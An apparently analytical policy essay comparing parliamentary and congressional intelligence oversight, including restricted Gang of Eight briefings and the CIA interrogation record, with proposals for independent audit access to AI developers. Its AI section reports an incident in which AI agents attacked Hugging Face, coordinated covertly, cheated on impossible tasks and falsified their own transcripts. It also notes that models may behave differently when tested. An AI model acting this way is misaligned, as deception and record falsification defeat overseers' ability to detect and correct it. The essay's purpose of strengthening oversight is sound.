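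The British committee's other complaint is about independence. The Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, employs the committee's staff, and the committee has overseen two of the department's units since 2013. Both sides agreed at the time that the staff should move out of the department, but they never did. The committee says that the Cabinet Office ignored its promises of safeguards and put "exceptional pressure" on the staff. Its chair, Lord Beamish, publicly warned of an "oversight crisis" (The Record, *British intelligence facing ‘oversight crisis’ from government interference*). This is the committee's account, but the arrangement creates a clear conflict of interest, because the Cabinet Office sets the budget of a committee that oversees part of it and so can limit an inquiry without refusing a document.

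The government can also narrow oversight by moving security work outside the committee's remit. Ministers have given security tasks to teams in other departments, including those for business and education, but the memorandum listing the organisations the committee oversees has not changed since 2013. Ordinary select committees cover these departments but lack the vetted staff and secure computers to examine secret work. Other expert bodies, such as the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, see classified material only within their own fields. Some security work may therefore get no effective parliamentary scrutiny, even though no minister has formally refused to provide information.

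The committee also did not exist from 30 May 2024, when it dissolved with Parliament before the general election, until its new members took their seats on 16 December. A report on Iran that the previous committee had finished in November 2023 was still going through checks in March 2025.

The government has since agreed to some of the committee's requests. In May 2025 officials confirmed 15 additional posts, and in April 2026 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, told the Commons that the Cabinet Office had agreed to the increase in budget and resources the committee had requested, as Parallel Parliament's *Intelligence and Security Committee* (2026) records. The committee also wants its own office outside the Cabinet Office, which it expects will require amending the 2013 Act.

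## What did restricted briefings do to accountability?

A government that does not want to refuse information outright can give it to a few legislators instead of a whole committee. In a restricted briefing, the chosen members hear or read the secret, but they may not take notes away, consult staff or tell colleagues. American officials briefed Congress this way on two of the most disputed programmes of the years after 2001, warrantless surveillance of international communications and the CIA's secret detention of terrorism suspects.

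### The Gang of Eight rule

President Carter did not tell the intelligence committees beforehand about the failed 1980 mission to free American hostages in Iran. Senator Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, thought this showed distrust and suggested that future presidents could at least tell a smaller group. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* partly credits his suggestion for the restricted-briefing rule that Congress adopted later that year.

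The American rule on restricted briefings applies to covert actions, which try to influence events abroad while hiding the American government's role. The president must approve each one in a "finding", normally a written decision that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* normally requires the president to report the finding to both intelligence committees before the action begins. The president may instead inform only the Gang of Eight, made up of the chair and senior minority member of each committee and the two party leaders in each chamber, if limiting access is essential "to meet extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States".

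The president can also act without advance notice, but must then inform the full committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. In 1991 congressional negotiators took this to mean within a few days. President George H. W. Bush claimed a constitutional power to wait longer.

Congress tightened the rule in 2010.

| | Before 2010 | Since 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a finding | No explicit duty to report it in writing | In writing |
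| Reasons for telling only the eight | A statement, not necessarily written | A written statement |
| Time limit | None | Within 180 days, the president must give all committee members access or give the eight new written reasons |
| Other committee members | No stated right to know that the eight had received a notice | The president must tell them, with a general description |
| Significant changes to an action | Notice | Written notice, with criteria such as a significant risk of loss of life |
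| Record of who heard what | None required | Names and dates |

The committees can now also request the legal basis for an action. But the president can renew the restriction every 180 days, and only the eight receive the reasons. The description given to other members can be vague, because it has to be consistent with the president's reasons for secrecy. The House committee had wanted the committees to decide when to limit briefings, but the White House threatened a veto, and Congress adopted the Senate's milder changes.

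The statute does not itself forbid the eight from taking notes or consulting a lawyer. Its sponsors expected them to decide when to inform the full committees, under procedures the committees would write. The Congressional Research Service found no such procedures in the committees' rules. Members who took part in the briefings said the executive had insisted on whatever procedures existed.

It is also doubtful that the rule covered both programmes. The definition of covert action excludes activities whose primary purpose is to acquire intelligence. Dennis Blair, President Obama's first intelligence director, told the Senate committee that neither programme was a covert action, so neither should have been briefed only to the Gang of Eight. Secrecy News noted that this appeared to conflict with statements by the former CIA director Michael Hayden. Officials often briefed only the four committee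 leaders, a practice that the Congressional Research Service could not find in the statute or the committees' rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018) attributes limited briefings to both law and custom. A president who relies on custom may not have to follow the safeguards introduced by the 2010 reforms.

### Warrantless surveillance

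On 4 October 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept international communications to and from the United States that it linked to al-Qaeda. The NSA did this without the court orders required by the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, and it also collected records of calls and emails in bulk. Three weeks later, officials briefed the four committee leaders. In a 2009 review, five inspectors general, including the Justice Department's, reported about 49 briefings for members and staff up to January 2007. Only 17 took place before the press revealed the programme in December 2005.

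In October 2002 Hayden, then head of the NSA, testified in public to a joint inquiry by the two committees and asked them to find out where Americans wanted the line between security and liberty. The programme had been running for a year, but according to *Review of Senator John D. Rockefeller's Service on the Senate Select Committee* (Adler, Ekberg and colleagues, 2014), 13 of the Senate committee's 15 members and 18 of the House committee's 20 did not know about it. Current and former Rockefeller staff wrote the review, so it favours him, but it cites hearings and official reports for many of its details.

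Rockefeller became the Senate committee's senior Democrat in January 2003. The staff account dates his first briefing to that month, but UPI (2005) reported his staff as saying that he first heard of the programme in July. After a briefing on 17 July, he sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter saying that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult staff or counsel on his own. He wrote: "I feel unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities." Cheney did not reply.

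The full Gang of Eight first met about the programme on 10 March 2004, when Justice Department officials were refusing to certify parts of it as lawful. The White House called the meeting to tell the leaders about the impasse but did not invite anyone from the Justice Department. Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, later said there had been a consensus to continue. Rockefeller and two other Democrats who had attended denied this. No official record of the discussion has come out beyond Gonzales's notes. The president renewed the programme the next morning without the department's approval. A draft NSA report that Edward Snowden leaked lists the members' support among Hayden's reasons for continuing.

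After the *New York Times* exposed the programme, a reporter asked Bush about the "unchecked power" of the presidency. Bush replied, "There is oversight," and said his administration had briefed Congress a dozen times (Public Papers of the Presidents, *The President's News Conference*, 2005). Rockefeller released his letter the same day. Shrader's *Democrats say briefings on domestic wiretapping weren't approvals* reported that other Democrats also denied having approved the programme. The number of briefings was correct, but it did not show the public what members had been able to find out or whether they had agreed.

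### Detention and interrogation

The CIA's restricted briefings on its "enhanced" interrogation techniques also began after the techniques were in use. In August 2002, with the Justice Department's approval, the agency started using them on a prisoner called Abu Zubaydah. They included waterboarding, which makes the victim feel he is drowning. The leaders of the House committee first heard about the techniques on 4 September. According to Adler and colleagues, who cite the Senate committee's 2014 summary of its study, people at the briefing questioned whether the techniques were legal. An internal CIA email mentioned these questions, but the agency deleted the mention of them from its one-paragraph record of the briefing. It then used almost the same text to record the briefing of the Senate committee's leaders on 27 September.

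Bob Graham, the Senate committee's chairman, asked several times for more information. CIA officials discussed in internal emails how to get "off the hook on the cheap", and did not answer him before he left the committee. In spring and summer 2003, the agency also declined to answer other members' questions about the interrogation of Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the 11 September attacks.

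Rockefeller's staff cannot establish exactly what he heard, or when. He missed a briefing in February 2003. A CIA memorandum lists him as attending another in September, but there is no record that the briefing took place as scheduled, and the two staff directors did not remember it. The CIA's slides for that briefing contained false information about how humane and effective the programme was. In July 2004, after the agency's own inspector general had criticised the programme, Rockefeller and the Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, received another briefing. Notes show that both generally supported the interrogations but questioned whether the techniques worked.

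The full Senate committee received its first briefing on the programme on 6 September 2006, the day Bush publicly acknowledged it. By early 2005, the CIA had detained most of the 119 people it eventually held and had finished most of the interrogations that used the techniques.

### What the agency's records showed

In December 2007 the press reported that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations, which led the Senate committee to examine the agency's cables. The committee began a full study in 2009. Its staff read more than six million pages of CIA records and produced a report of about 6,700 pages. The committee published only a summary, in December 2014.

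The summary compares the records with testimony that Hayden, by then head of the CIA, gave to the committee in April 2007.

| What the committee heard | What its staff found in the records |
|---|---|
| The CIA had held 97 people and used the techniques on 30 | It held at least 119 over the life of the programme and used the techniques on at least 39 |
| It carefully screened its interrogators | Some had histories of violence or abusive behaviour |
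| Officers had never punched or kicked detainees | Officers had punched a prisoner who later died in custody |

The study also examined the 20 examples the CIA cited most often as evidence that the techniques worked, and found each wrong in fundamental respects.

The April 2007 testimony contained errors even though the whole committee heard it, so briefing more members did not by itself produce accurate information. The committee exposed the errors after it gained access to the agency's records. This suggests that a briefing with documents for eight people could reveal more than an oral briefing for 35, although the larger group would be better able to act on what it learned.

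#### The replies

In its June 2013 reply, the CIA accepted that it had been unprepared to run a detention programme, had managed it badly at first and had made some inaccurate claims. But it denied systematically or intentionally misleading Congress, and maintained that interrogating prisoners subjected to the techniques had produced valuable intelligence. Its director, John Brennan, later called it "unknowable" whether the agency could have obtained that intelligence without the techniques.

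Six Republicans on the committee wrote a dissent, arguing that the programme had produced important intelligence and that the CIA had not impeded oversight. They also criticised the majority for not interviewing anyone. A criminal investigation had made interviews difficult, but it had ended more than two years before the summary appeared. Interviews might have explained why officials made their claims and whether they knew the claims were false. They were less necessary for establishing the number of prisoners, which the staff could count from the records. The evidence that members received inaccurate information is therefore stronger than the evidence that individual officials lied.

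#### The dispute over the computers

The CIA made the committee's staff work at a site it had leased in Virginia, on computers it supplied. It had agreed to keep its own employees out of the committee's part of the network, except for technical support. Senator Dianne Feinstein, then the committee's chair, told the Senate in March 2014 that the agency had cut off the staff's access to about 920 documents in 2010. She also said that an internal CIA review, which her staff had found on the network, supported some of the criticisms that the agency disputed in its official reply.

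When the CIA suspected that the staff had obtained this review improperly, its employees searched the committee's part of the network. The agency also asked the Justice Department to consider whether the staff had committed a crime. In July 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that five employees had improperly accessed the committee's files, and Brennan apologised. The Justice Department prosecuted nobody on either side. A review board appointed by Brennan later recommended no punishment, partly because the two sides had never clearly agreed on the rules for the network.

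The White House also held back about 9,400 documents the committee had requested, without formally claiming executive privilege, the president's power to keep some communications from Congress. The committee could not know whether those documents would have changed its conclusions. Even with its own staff and millions of pages, it depended on the agency's computers and on the president's decision about which records to release.

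### How the restrictions weakened oversight

Members could not check what they heard. An example from the Justice Department shows how much this mattered. Until May 2003, John Yoo was the only lawyer in the department's office of government legal advice who knew about the surveillance programme. Even his supervisor did not know. Yoo concluded that FISA could not restrict the president's wartime surveillance. He did not mention a section of FISA that allows surveillance without a warrant for only 15 days after Congress declares war. That section suggests that the law does apply in wartime.

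Patrick Philbin took over Yoo's role and began raising concerns with the attorney general in August 2003, a few weeks after Rockefeller had complained that he could not consult a lawyer. Jack Goldsmith, who had also recently been given access, soon shared Philbin's concerns. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that giving so few people access had prevented the department from adequately reviewing the programme's legality in its early phase. A lawyer for the Senate committee might not have found the same flaw, but Rockefeller could not consult one to find out.

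It is less clear whether members could act. Roberts told The Washington Times (2005) that he was "puzzled" by Rockefeller's letter. He said that a senator had ways to oppose a programme, and that he did not remember Rockefeller objecting. Peter Hoekstra, a Republican who led the House committee, said he had once complained to Bush and got a policy changed. The Congressional Research Service adds that the eight can try to cut off funding for a covert action, because the CIA's reserve for such actions needs replenishing each year. But they would have to persuade committee colleagues who might not know the action exists.

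Party politics also limited what Rockefeller could do. In 2005 he openly sought an investigation of CIA detention, with the support of every Democrat on the committee. The Republican majority refused, and Cheney opposed the idea at a private meeting. That November, the Senate rejected an independent commission by 55 to 43. The CIA destroyed its interrogation tapes the next day. Its top lawyer had warned days earlier that a commission would expose the tapes.

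But Congress also acted without full briefings. It passed limits on the treatment of detainees in late 2005, after newspapers had revealed abuse and secret prisons. Once every member of the committees knew about the programme, Congress voted to restrict CIA interrogators to the army's methods. Bush vetoed that bill in 2008. Wider knowledge may have helped the bill pass, but Democrats had also won control of Congress in the meantime.

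The ban on telling colleagues had more direct effects. At a hearing in July 2005, Senator Carl Levin publicly asked for a secret Justice Department opinion that approved particular interrogation methods. Rockefeller and Roberts had received it a year earlier, attached to the inspector general's report, under rules that barred them from sharing it. Levin did not know that Rockefeller had access to the opinion, and at the same hearing he read out a statement by Rockefeller, who was absent, about the dangers of secret legal opinions.

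Even the two party leaders on a committee could know different things. According to a CIA list, officials told Roberts in February 2003 that the agency had filmed interrogations. Rockefeller's notes show that he asked about filming two years later, and that the CIA official did not tell him the tapes existed. If both records are right, Roberts, the committee's chairman, could have corrected that answer.

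The briefings also let officials share the blame later. Besides Bush's reply to the reporter, defenders of the interrogations cited Rockefeller's remark on CNN in 2003 that he would not "take anything off the table" for Mohammed. Rockefeller had also said that Mohammed would be in American hands and his interrogators would be "proper" with him. In May 2009 the CIA produced a list of its briefings to Congress that included the unconfirmed one of September 2003 and named the wrong staff director at another. Members who could not keep notes could not easily dispute such a list. Rockefeller took seven pages of notes at a briefing in March 2005, and his staff could later identify what the CIA had left out.

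Members still bear some responsibility. Hayden told investigators that nobody at the surveillance briefings ever suggested that the NSA stop. Rockefeller's letter shows that a member could put an objection in writing, and the restrictions do not explain why so few did.

### Can partial oversight be worse than none?

Wills and Buckland warn that partial oversight can do more harm than no oversight because it gives false assurance, but they do not test this claim. It holds in these cases only if the briefings made the programmes last longer or do more harm than if nobody in Congress had known.

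The evidence for that is thin. The president authorised the surveillance before any member of Congress heard of it, and the CIA began using its techniques before it briefed Congress. The briefings could not have reassured the public while the programmes were secret, because the briefings were secret too. They may have reassured officials, as Hayden's reliance on the members' support suggests. But the president had renewed the surveillance over the Justice Department's objections, so he might have done the same without the meeting.

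Partial access also did some good. Rockefeller received the inspector general's report under tight restrictions, but in the same months he began to doubt the CIA's claims and then to seek an investigation. His letter to Cheney later gave the public evidence against the claim that Congress had been able to oversee the programme. Without any briefings, he would not have sought the investigation or written the letter.

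False assurance was greatest after disclosure, when officials cited the briefings as proof of oversight. This could have persuaded Congress not to investigate, but in the surveillance case it did not fully work, since all members of the Senate committee received some access within six months. The restricted briefings were clearly worse than briefing the full committees, with documents and staff, but these cases do not show that they were worse than telling nobody.

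### The case for restricted briefings

Secrecy is the main argument for telling only a few members. Congress has leaked secrets before, including the Pike committee's report in 1976, and a president who fears a leak may not tell anyone. The few members who knew about the surveillance programme apparently kept it secret, the committee leaders for four years and the full Gang of Eight for less than two years. When a newspaper revealed the programme, at least one of its sources was a Justice Department lawyer. This supports telling only a few members, but it doesn't show that the rest of the committee members would have leaked it.

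Officials may also speak more frankly to a small group. The March 2004 meeting offers some support for this, because the White House told the leaders about a legal dispute that it might have hidden from the full committees. The CIA's briefings are evidence against it, because even with an audience of two senators and two aides, the agency planned to use slides that misdescribed its programme.

Private objections have sometimes led to restraint. Besides Hoekstra's example, *Time* reported in 2004 that the administration had scaled back a secret plan to influence Iraq's coming election after Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic leader in the House, objected strongly. The journalist Seymour Hersh later reported in *The New Yorker* that an operation had gone ahead outside the usual channels. If he was right, Pelosi's objection limited the plan she had heard about, but she could not tell whether another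 had replaced it.

These arguments are strongest for a short operation such as a hostage rescue, in which a leak could kill people within hours, and weaker for a programme that runs for years. The negotiators of 1991 similarly wanted Gang of Eight notices only for actions of extraordinary sensitivity or risk to life. Excluding a lawyer with security clearance is harder to justify in either case, because one more reader adds little risk and may find a serious mistake.

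### Disputes in 2025 and 2026

Recent disputes have been about whether even the Gang of Eight are told in time, and whether members of both parties are. Before American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the Trump administration informed the Republican leaders of both chambers. The Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, got a call with few details shortly before the strikes, while the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees said they had no advance notice. The White House replied that it had made bipartisan courtesy calls. Days later, after the press obtained an early intelligence assessment of the damage, officials said they would share less classified information with Congress, although they had not shown that anyone in Congress had leaked the assessment.

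That October, the administration briefed only Republican senators on its legal case for attacking boats it said were carrying drugs. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, protested. Briefing only its own party lets an administration avoid the members most likely to object and still say that it has informed Congress.

In January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, without advance notice to the Gang of Eight. President Trump said Congress might have leaked the plan, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said prior notice would have endangered the mission. The risk was real, but Congress had created the Gang of Eight rule for a similar case, a secret raid in which a leak could cost lives.

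The rule may not have applied to any of these operations, because the definition of covert action excludes traditional military activities. Another law requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and to consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance". As with the surveillance programme, legislators had a stronger claim to advance notice of an operation if it counted as a covert action, and the executive was the first to decide whether it did.

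## What do the committees' experiences imply for AI audit access?

Intelligence services and AI developers both hold secret information that overseers need. Some differences between them weaken the case for giving AI auditors the same powers as the committees, while others are reasons to give auditors more access than the committees have.

### How far does the comparison hold?

A legislature needs a better reason to send inspectors into an AI developer than into an intelligence service. The state can set almost any terms of access for its own officials, but a developer is a private company with legal rights against the state, including protection for its trade secrets. The danger a model poses to other people can be that reason, though it justifies access to a test of the model's hacking ability more easily than to a marketing plan. Private ownership also helps overseers, because a developer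 can lobby against a bill but can't vote it down or cut the committee's staff. In Britain and Canada, the governments that refused the committees information usually controlled the majority that could have changed the law.

Information leaked from a developer can enrich a competitor, which may be the evaluator's next client. This justifies strict conditions on access to training methods. But competition also lets evaluators compare developers, while intelligence committees rarely have anything similar to compare. If one developer says it cannot log what its agents do, an evaluator who has seen a rival do it knows the excuse is poor.

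Voters can remove a legislator who oversees badly, but evaluators at organizations such as METR and Apollo Research are unelected. They therefore shouldn't decide alone how much risk the public must accept, but this is no reason to give them less information. Being unelected also makes them simpler to vet, because the German objection to vetting elected overseers doesn't apply. An independent agency can vet them like any contractor.

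An evaluator can repeat a test, so she depends less on written records than a committee does. But this advantage lasts only as long as she can use the model. OpenAI deactivated the main model involved in the Hugging Face attack, so the investigators were left with records and interviews, much as a committee is. Rerunning a model also cannot show what managers knew.

One reason to give AI overseers more access than the committees have is that some models can recognise when they are being tested. Officials may behave better during an inspection, but that does not change what they did before it. A model might behave well in every test an evaluator runs, so the evaluator also needs records of its ordinary use. She needs more than one set of records because some agents in the Hugging Face case falsified parts of their own transcripts.

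### Bank examiners and financial auditors

American bank examiners already have the access that many AI evaluators want. Federal law lets them examine all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, according to the Federal Reserve's review. The supervisors had seen many of the problems but did not force the bank to fix them in time. The bank's customers had no right to see the warnings, and examiners' ratings of individual banks are also confidential.

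Financial auditors publish their opinions. In Britain, an auditor has a legal right to a company's books and to explanations from its staff, and if she does not get what she needs, she must say so in her report. The weakness of this arrangement is that the company pays her. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned more from other services to Enron than from auditing its accounts, which later proved false. Desai, whose firm sells AI assurance, similarly warns that an evaluator who helped design a developer's controls may not judge them objectively.

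AI overseers could have examiners' access and auditors' duty to report gaps. The intelligence committees are a better model for reporting confidential findings to elected members, which neither examiners nor auditors do routinely.

### Six proposals

A legislature could put the following proposals into law. Until then, developers and evaluators could write most of them into contracts.

#### Original records as well as briefings

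Original documents led the British committee to revise its 2007 findings on rendition and exposed errors in what the CIA had told the US Senate. The OpenAI investigation is a useful test of whether original documents change what overseers conclude, because the investigators recorded how their evidence grew.

METR began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and received about 200 more during the first visit. To find out how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to their senders in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity. It then supplied a much larger set for a third visit. The investigators learned only on that visit,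 with more data and a new search, that agents had succeeded in falsifying records. If they had stopped after the second visit, they would have missed this when reporting whether the agents hid their actions.

Original records can also overwhelm an overseer. The investigators could not read all of theirs, but a random sample of 100 messages was enough to show that most of the activity was missing. Wills and Buckland note that intelligence services also fear "fishing expeditions", in which overseers search without a proper reason. The law can restrain such searches, as in Norway, where the expert committee is instructed not to seek more classified information than its monitoring requires. Briefings remain useful as a guide to the records, since even overseers who can log in to a service's files may need its staff to explain them.

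An AI overseer's right of access should extend to people who have left the developer. Belgium's expert committee can order former intelligence officers to testify under oath. Its Dutch counterpart needed the government's permission to hear former officials, and complained about this. Many of the people who trained a developer's earlier models now work elsewhere and may have signed confidentiality agreements, so an access law would have to override those agreements when they testify to an overseer.

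#### Written refusals that someone else can review

When Theresa May refused to give the British committee the witnesses it wanted, nobody could overrule her. An undisclosed omission can do more harm than a refusal, as the committee's mistaken finding about Martin Mubanga showed. If a developer had to list in writing everything it was withholding, and why, it would find it harder to leave something out and later blame a misunderstanding.

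Review can be slow, and the reviewer may defer to the body that holds the secrets. German legislators sought the NSA's selector lists in 2015, and a court ruled against them in October 2016. An AI developer might replace a model twice before a court settled a similar dispute about it.

An audit contract could avoid most of that delay by naming a reviewer in advance, such as a retired judge with a technical adviser, and giving the reviewer five working days to decide. A regulator would still need the courts for serious disputes. During a dispute, the evaluator could mark any conclusion that depended on the missing material as incomplete. The reviewer would sometimes side with the developer, and should do so when an evaluator asks for weights she doesn't need. Even then, the evaluator would know what she had not seen, as the German legislators did.

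#### The overseer's own technical staff and computing budget

Wills and Buckland call extensive access "futile" if an oversight body lacks the capacity to use it. OpenAI's investigators had to rely on the company for both their computing and the AI model that read most of the transcripts.

Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees surveillance, can consult a small panel of technical experts. The *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019* says the panel gave "crucial support" in investigating a serious compliance failure and that its members also attended inspections in person.

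A public body will struggle to match a developer's pay or keep up with its research. Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers* similarly questions whether the British panel's six experts are a match for MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. But an overseer only has to check the developer's claims, which usually takes fewer people than building the model. The investigators used $400,000 in credits, about half of one percent of the AI Security Institute's annual funding. An overseer with her own budget could pay for a second AI model to check the first. Goyal and colleagues also point out that the two sides can negotiate over extra data and computing when a developer will not give access to a model's internals.

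#### A right to say that something was withheld

Senator Rockefeller could not tell his colleagues what he had been unable to check, and officials later cited the briefings as proof of oversight. A right to report refusals would make it harder for officials to use an overseer this way. Wills and Buckland think publicizing refusals can persuade an agency to co-operate, because obstruction may lead parliament and the public to demand stronger powers for its overseers.

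A notice that material has been removed may itself reveal too much. Even a short phrase can reveal too much, as American officials argued about the Pike committee's reference to Egypt. Attackers who read that a developer had removed two pages about a flaw in its login system would know where to look.

Usually the evaluator can avoid this by naming the category of missing information and the conclusion it affects. METR's report has many small examples. It replaces part of one agent's name with "big" and cites intellectual property as the reason, apparently because the name revealed how much computing the agent could use. Readers don't see the number but can still follow what the agent did. If even the category would help an attacker, the evaluator could tell a regulator at once and the public after the developer has fixed the flaw.

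#### Permission to consult cleared experts

Rockefeller could not ask a lawyer about the surveillance programme, and the government's own legal analysis had a serious gap. Evaluators can also lack the right specialist. The OpenAI investigators said in a footnote that they did not know what two phrases meant in an important message about falsifying records. An expert in that kind of attack might have been able to explain them.

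Each extra reader adds some risk of a leak, but conflicts of interest are a more serious problem, because the people who best understand a frontier model often work for a competitor or hope to. Before the audit, the evaluator and the developer could agree on a short list of specialists from universities and government laboratories. These specialists would see only the extracts they needed and would accept a cooling-off period before joining a rival. The British panel, whose members include academics, shows that this can work with very sensitive material. Brundage and colleagues add that companies already show confidential information to potential buyers and to the security testers they hire.

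#### An expert body that reports to elected members

In the Netherlands, the parliamentary intelligence committee receives the expert review committee's secret findings. In November 2025, the government sent parliament two of the expert committee's reports (Staten-Generaal, 2025). It sent the secret part to the intelligence committee in an annex, along with its own classified response. The intelligence committee's members can also discuss the experts' work without the intelligence services present. At a members-only meeting in January 2024, they considered a letter from the expert committee about one of its investigations (Dutch House of Representatives, 2025).

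A body such as Britain's AI Security Institute could do the same for AI if Parliament gave it a right of access and made it independent of ministers. It would publish one version of each report and give a fuller one to a few legislators. This goes further than the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, who would send unredacted reports to a company's board, its executives and sometimes regulators.

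Wills and Buckland argue that legislators should not see less than experts, because an oversight body's access should depend on its mandate and legislators in many countries have kept secrets well. Letting elected members see only what experts choose to report would add another filter to the information members receive.

Legislators could therefore keep a right to see the underlying files on a particular question. Hungary's law let its committee obtain details of intelligence methods if two-thirds of the members voted for it, but Wills and Buckland warn that members of the governing party seldom vote against the government. For AI, a lower threshold, such as a third of the members, would let the opposition use the right but stop a single member from using it to look for material that could embarrass a rival party. Party loyalty should also be less of a problem when the secrets belong to a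 company, unless the government sees that company as a national champion.

### What would have changed at OpenAI?

The table applies the proposals to the investigation of August 2026.

| Terms in August 2026 | Terms under the proposals | What the investigators might have learned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI retrieved each dataset | They search the logs themselves, going back to May | Whether agents had used the message board to attack other targets |
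| OpenAI excluded earlier and later events, and its own safeguards | Written reasons, and a reviewer who can overrule them | Whether the safety filters that OpenAI had switched off for the test would have stopped the attack |
| OpenAI supplied the computing and the AI reader | Their own budget and a second AI reader | Whether the first reader had played down the agents' deception |
| OpenAI could redact anything non-public | Redactions only in fixed categories, with a public note on whether each was justified | Nothing new, but the public would know which conclusions had lost evidence |
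| Three investigators, who could question OpenAI's researchers | Outside specialists as well | What the unexplained messages meant |
| Only OpenAI received the full report | A public body and a few legislators also receive it | Whether OpenAI's fixes matched the findings, if that body followed up |

The investigators would have gained most from examining what happened just before the attack. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage in the internal system they had been using to leave each other messages. OpenAI began a security investigation the next day and paused some evaluations. On 6 July it switched to a fresh copy of the system, which erased the messages. It approved new experiments on 7 July, and by the following afternoon agents were communicating again. A regulator would want to know who approved the restart and whether they knew about the earlier messages. According to Fortune's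 *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's own 37-page report covers events before and after the attack. However, the agreement did not let the investigators check the report's claims.

The agreement's limits also kept METR from pursuing some leads. One researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why hundreds of them followed each other's instructions, but METR could not look into this. It also could not examine whether the main model had contributed to OpenAI's products indirectly, for instance by generating training data for them.

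With access to the main model, the investigators could have given it only solvable tasks and seen whether it still cheated. The hacking test's developers estimated that 30% to 40% of its tasks were impossible, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. OpenAI had good reason to restrict access to the model after the attack, but it could have let the investigators run a copy on isolated computers. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* saw no good reason to keep even OpenAI's own researchers from the model permanently.

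OpenAI could fairly have kept a good deal from the public. Publishing working passwords, unfixed flaws or Hugging Face's private data would have helped attackers or harmed a victim. Details of how OpenAI trained the main model and how much computing power it gave each agent might have helped competitors. Its limit of 30 raw excerpts of the agents' reasoning is harder to justify. Competitors can train their own models on such reasoning, but a few dozen more excerpts would have helped them little. None of this justified excluding the restart decision or the quality of OpenAI's fixes from the investigation, because the investigators could have examined both and left any dangerous details out of the public report.

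OpenAI might have refused such terms and invited nobody. Goyal and colleagues describe the six-day visit as the only external investigation, and note that the attack fell outside California's incident-reporting duty, which covers a narrow set of harms such as deaths and injuries. Voluntary contracts cannot guarantee an external investigation, because a developer can choose not to hire a demanding evaluator. For serious incidents, overseers need a legal right to investigate without an invitation, as air accident investigators have.

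### AI inside intelligence and military agencies

An agency that uses AI in secret presents both oversight problems. Classification hides the agency's actions from outsiders, and even the officials who use the AI system may not understand how it works. Ashley Deeks, an American law professor, calls this combination a "double black box" in her 2025 book of that name.

Suppose an agency's model ranks a man as a likely threat based on his phone records. A committee wants to know whether the ranking was lawful and accurate, and who is responsible if it was wrong. The officer in charge can describe the software but can't explain the ranking. In *The Double Black Box*, a Just Security summary of her book, Deeks argues that AI makes all three questions harder to answer. She points to the American military's use of AI to search drone footage for threatening activity and, eventually, for potential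 targets. *Losing public law values*, a Miller Center piece about the same book, adds that AI tools shift power from an agency's lawyers to its engineers. In the phone-records example, an engineer could add thousands of people to the list of likely threats by changing the model's threshold, without asking a lawyer.

Deeks does not expect any single remedy to be enough. She suggests that Congress regulate high-risk national security AI with a law modelled on the covert action statute, or at least require agencies to report on their use of AI. She also proposes a joint congressional committee on AI with a permanent staff. Executive branch lawyers would review risky tools before agencies used them.

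The covert action statute would be risky to copy unchanged. It made presidents report more, but it also produced the Gang of Eight, and it lets the executive decide first whether an operation counts as a covert action. An agency could similarly decide that its software was not "high-risk". Congress could reduce this danger by listing the uses the law covers, such as choosing targets or selecting people for surveillance, and by letting the committees' technical staff see the test results.

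Deeks also sees foreign allies and technology companies as possible checks, because agencies need their co-operation and because these allies and companies may know which tools an agency uses. They can refuse to help with a system they consider dangerous. But they have their own interests, and neither has to tell a legislature what it knows. In Germany, the third-party rule allowed an ally to keep evidence from parliament by objecting to its disclosure.

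#### What the oversight bodies have published

Oversight bodies have begun to examine agencies' AI, mostly through documents and questions. IGIS (2024), a preliminary inquiry by Australia's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, covered six agencies in under three months. The office sent each agency written questions and followed up where necessary. It also considered how the agencies' AI might affect its own ability to oversee them. IGIS (2026) stated in May that the office still did not use AI in its oversight work, though it had started to explore doing so.

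New Zealand's Inspector-General, Brendan Horsley, published a fuller account, *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* (2026), which summarises a classified review of the country's two intelligence agencies. He found that both had approached AI cautiously and neither relied on its outputs for decisions. They used it for tasks such as sorting large amounts of data for people to analyse. However, guidance was scattered across the agencies' filing systems, and some documents did not explain the risks well enough. The public summary describes policies and controls but no tests of the systems themselves.

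Horsley also notes that New Zealand's intelligence act does not mention AI, so an agency needs a warrant for an otherwise unlawful intrusion but not for the AI it uses to carry it out. An overseer who checks only the warrant could miss a model that misreads the data.

The Dutch expert committee has looked at the data behind such models. *Dutch secret services AIVD en MIVD still haven’t gotten their processes in* (2026), an article by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, reports the committee's finding that the services gave too many people access to bulk data and kept it too long. According to the group's *The intelligence services want more power* (2026), the services also appear to have used such data to develop AI without permission. Bits of Freedom campaigns against wider surveillance powers, so its account may be harsher than the committee's. If the services did use the data this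 way, testing the finished model would probably not have revealed the breach.

In Britain, IPCO (2025) announced a framework from the Commissioner's technical panel for judging whether a use of AI is proportionate. In Canada, NSIRA's *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025) was still in progress in December 2025. It will examine how Canada's security agencies define, use and oversee AI. According to CJME, the agencies have used AI for tasks from translating documents to detecting malware.

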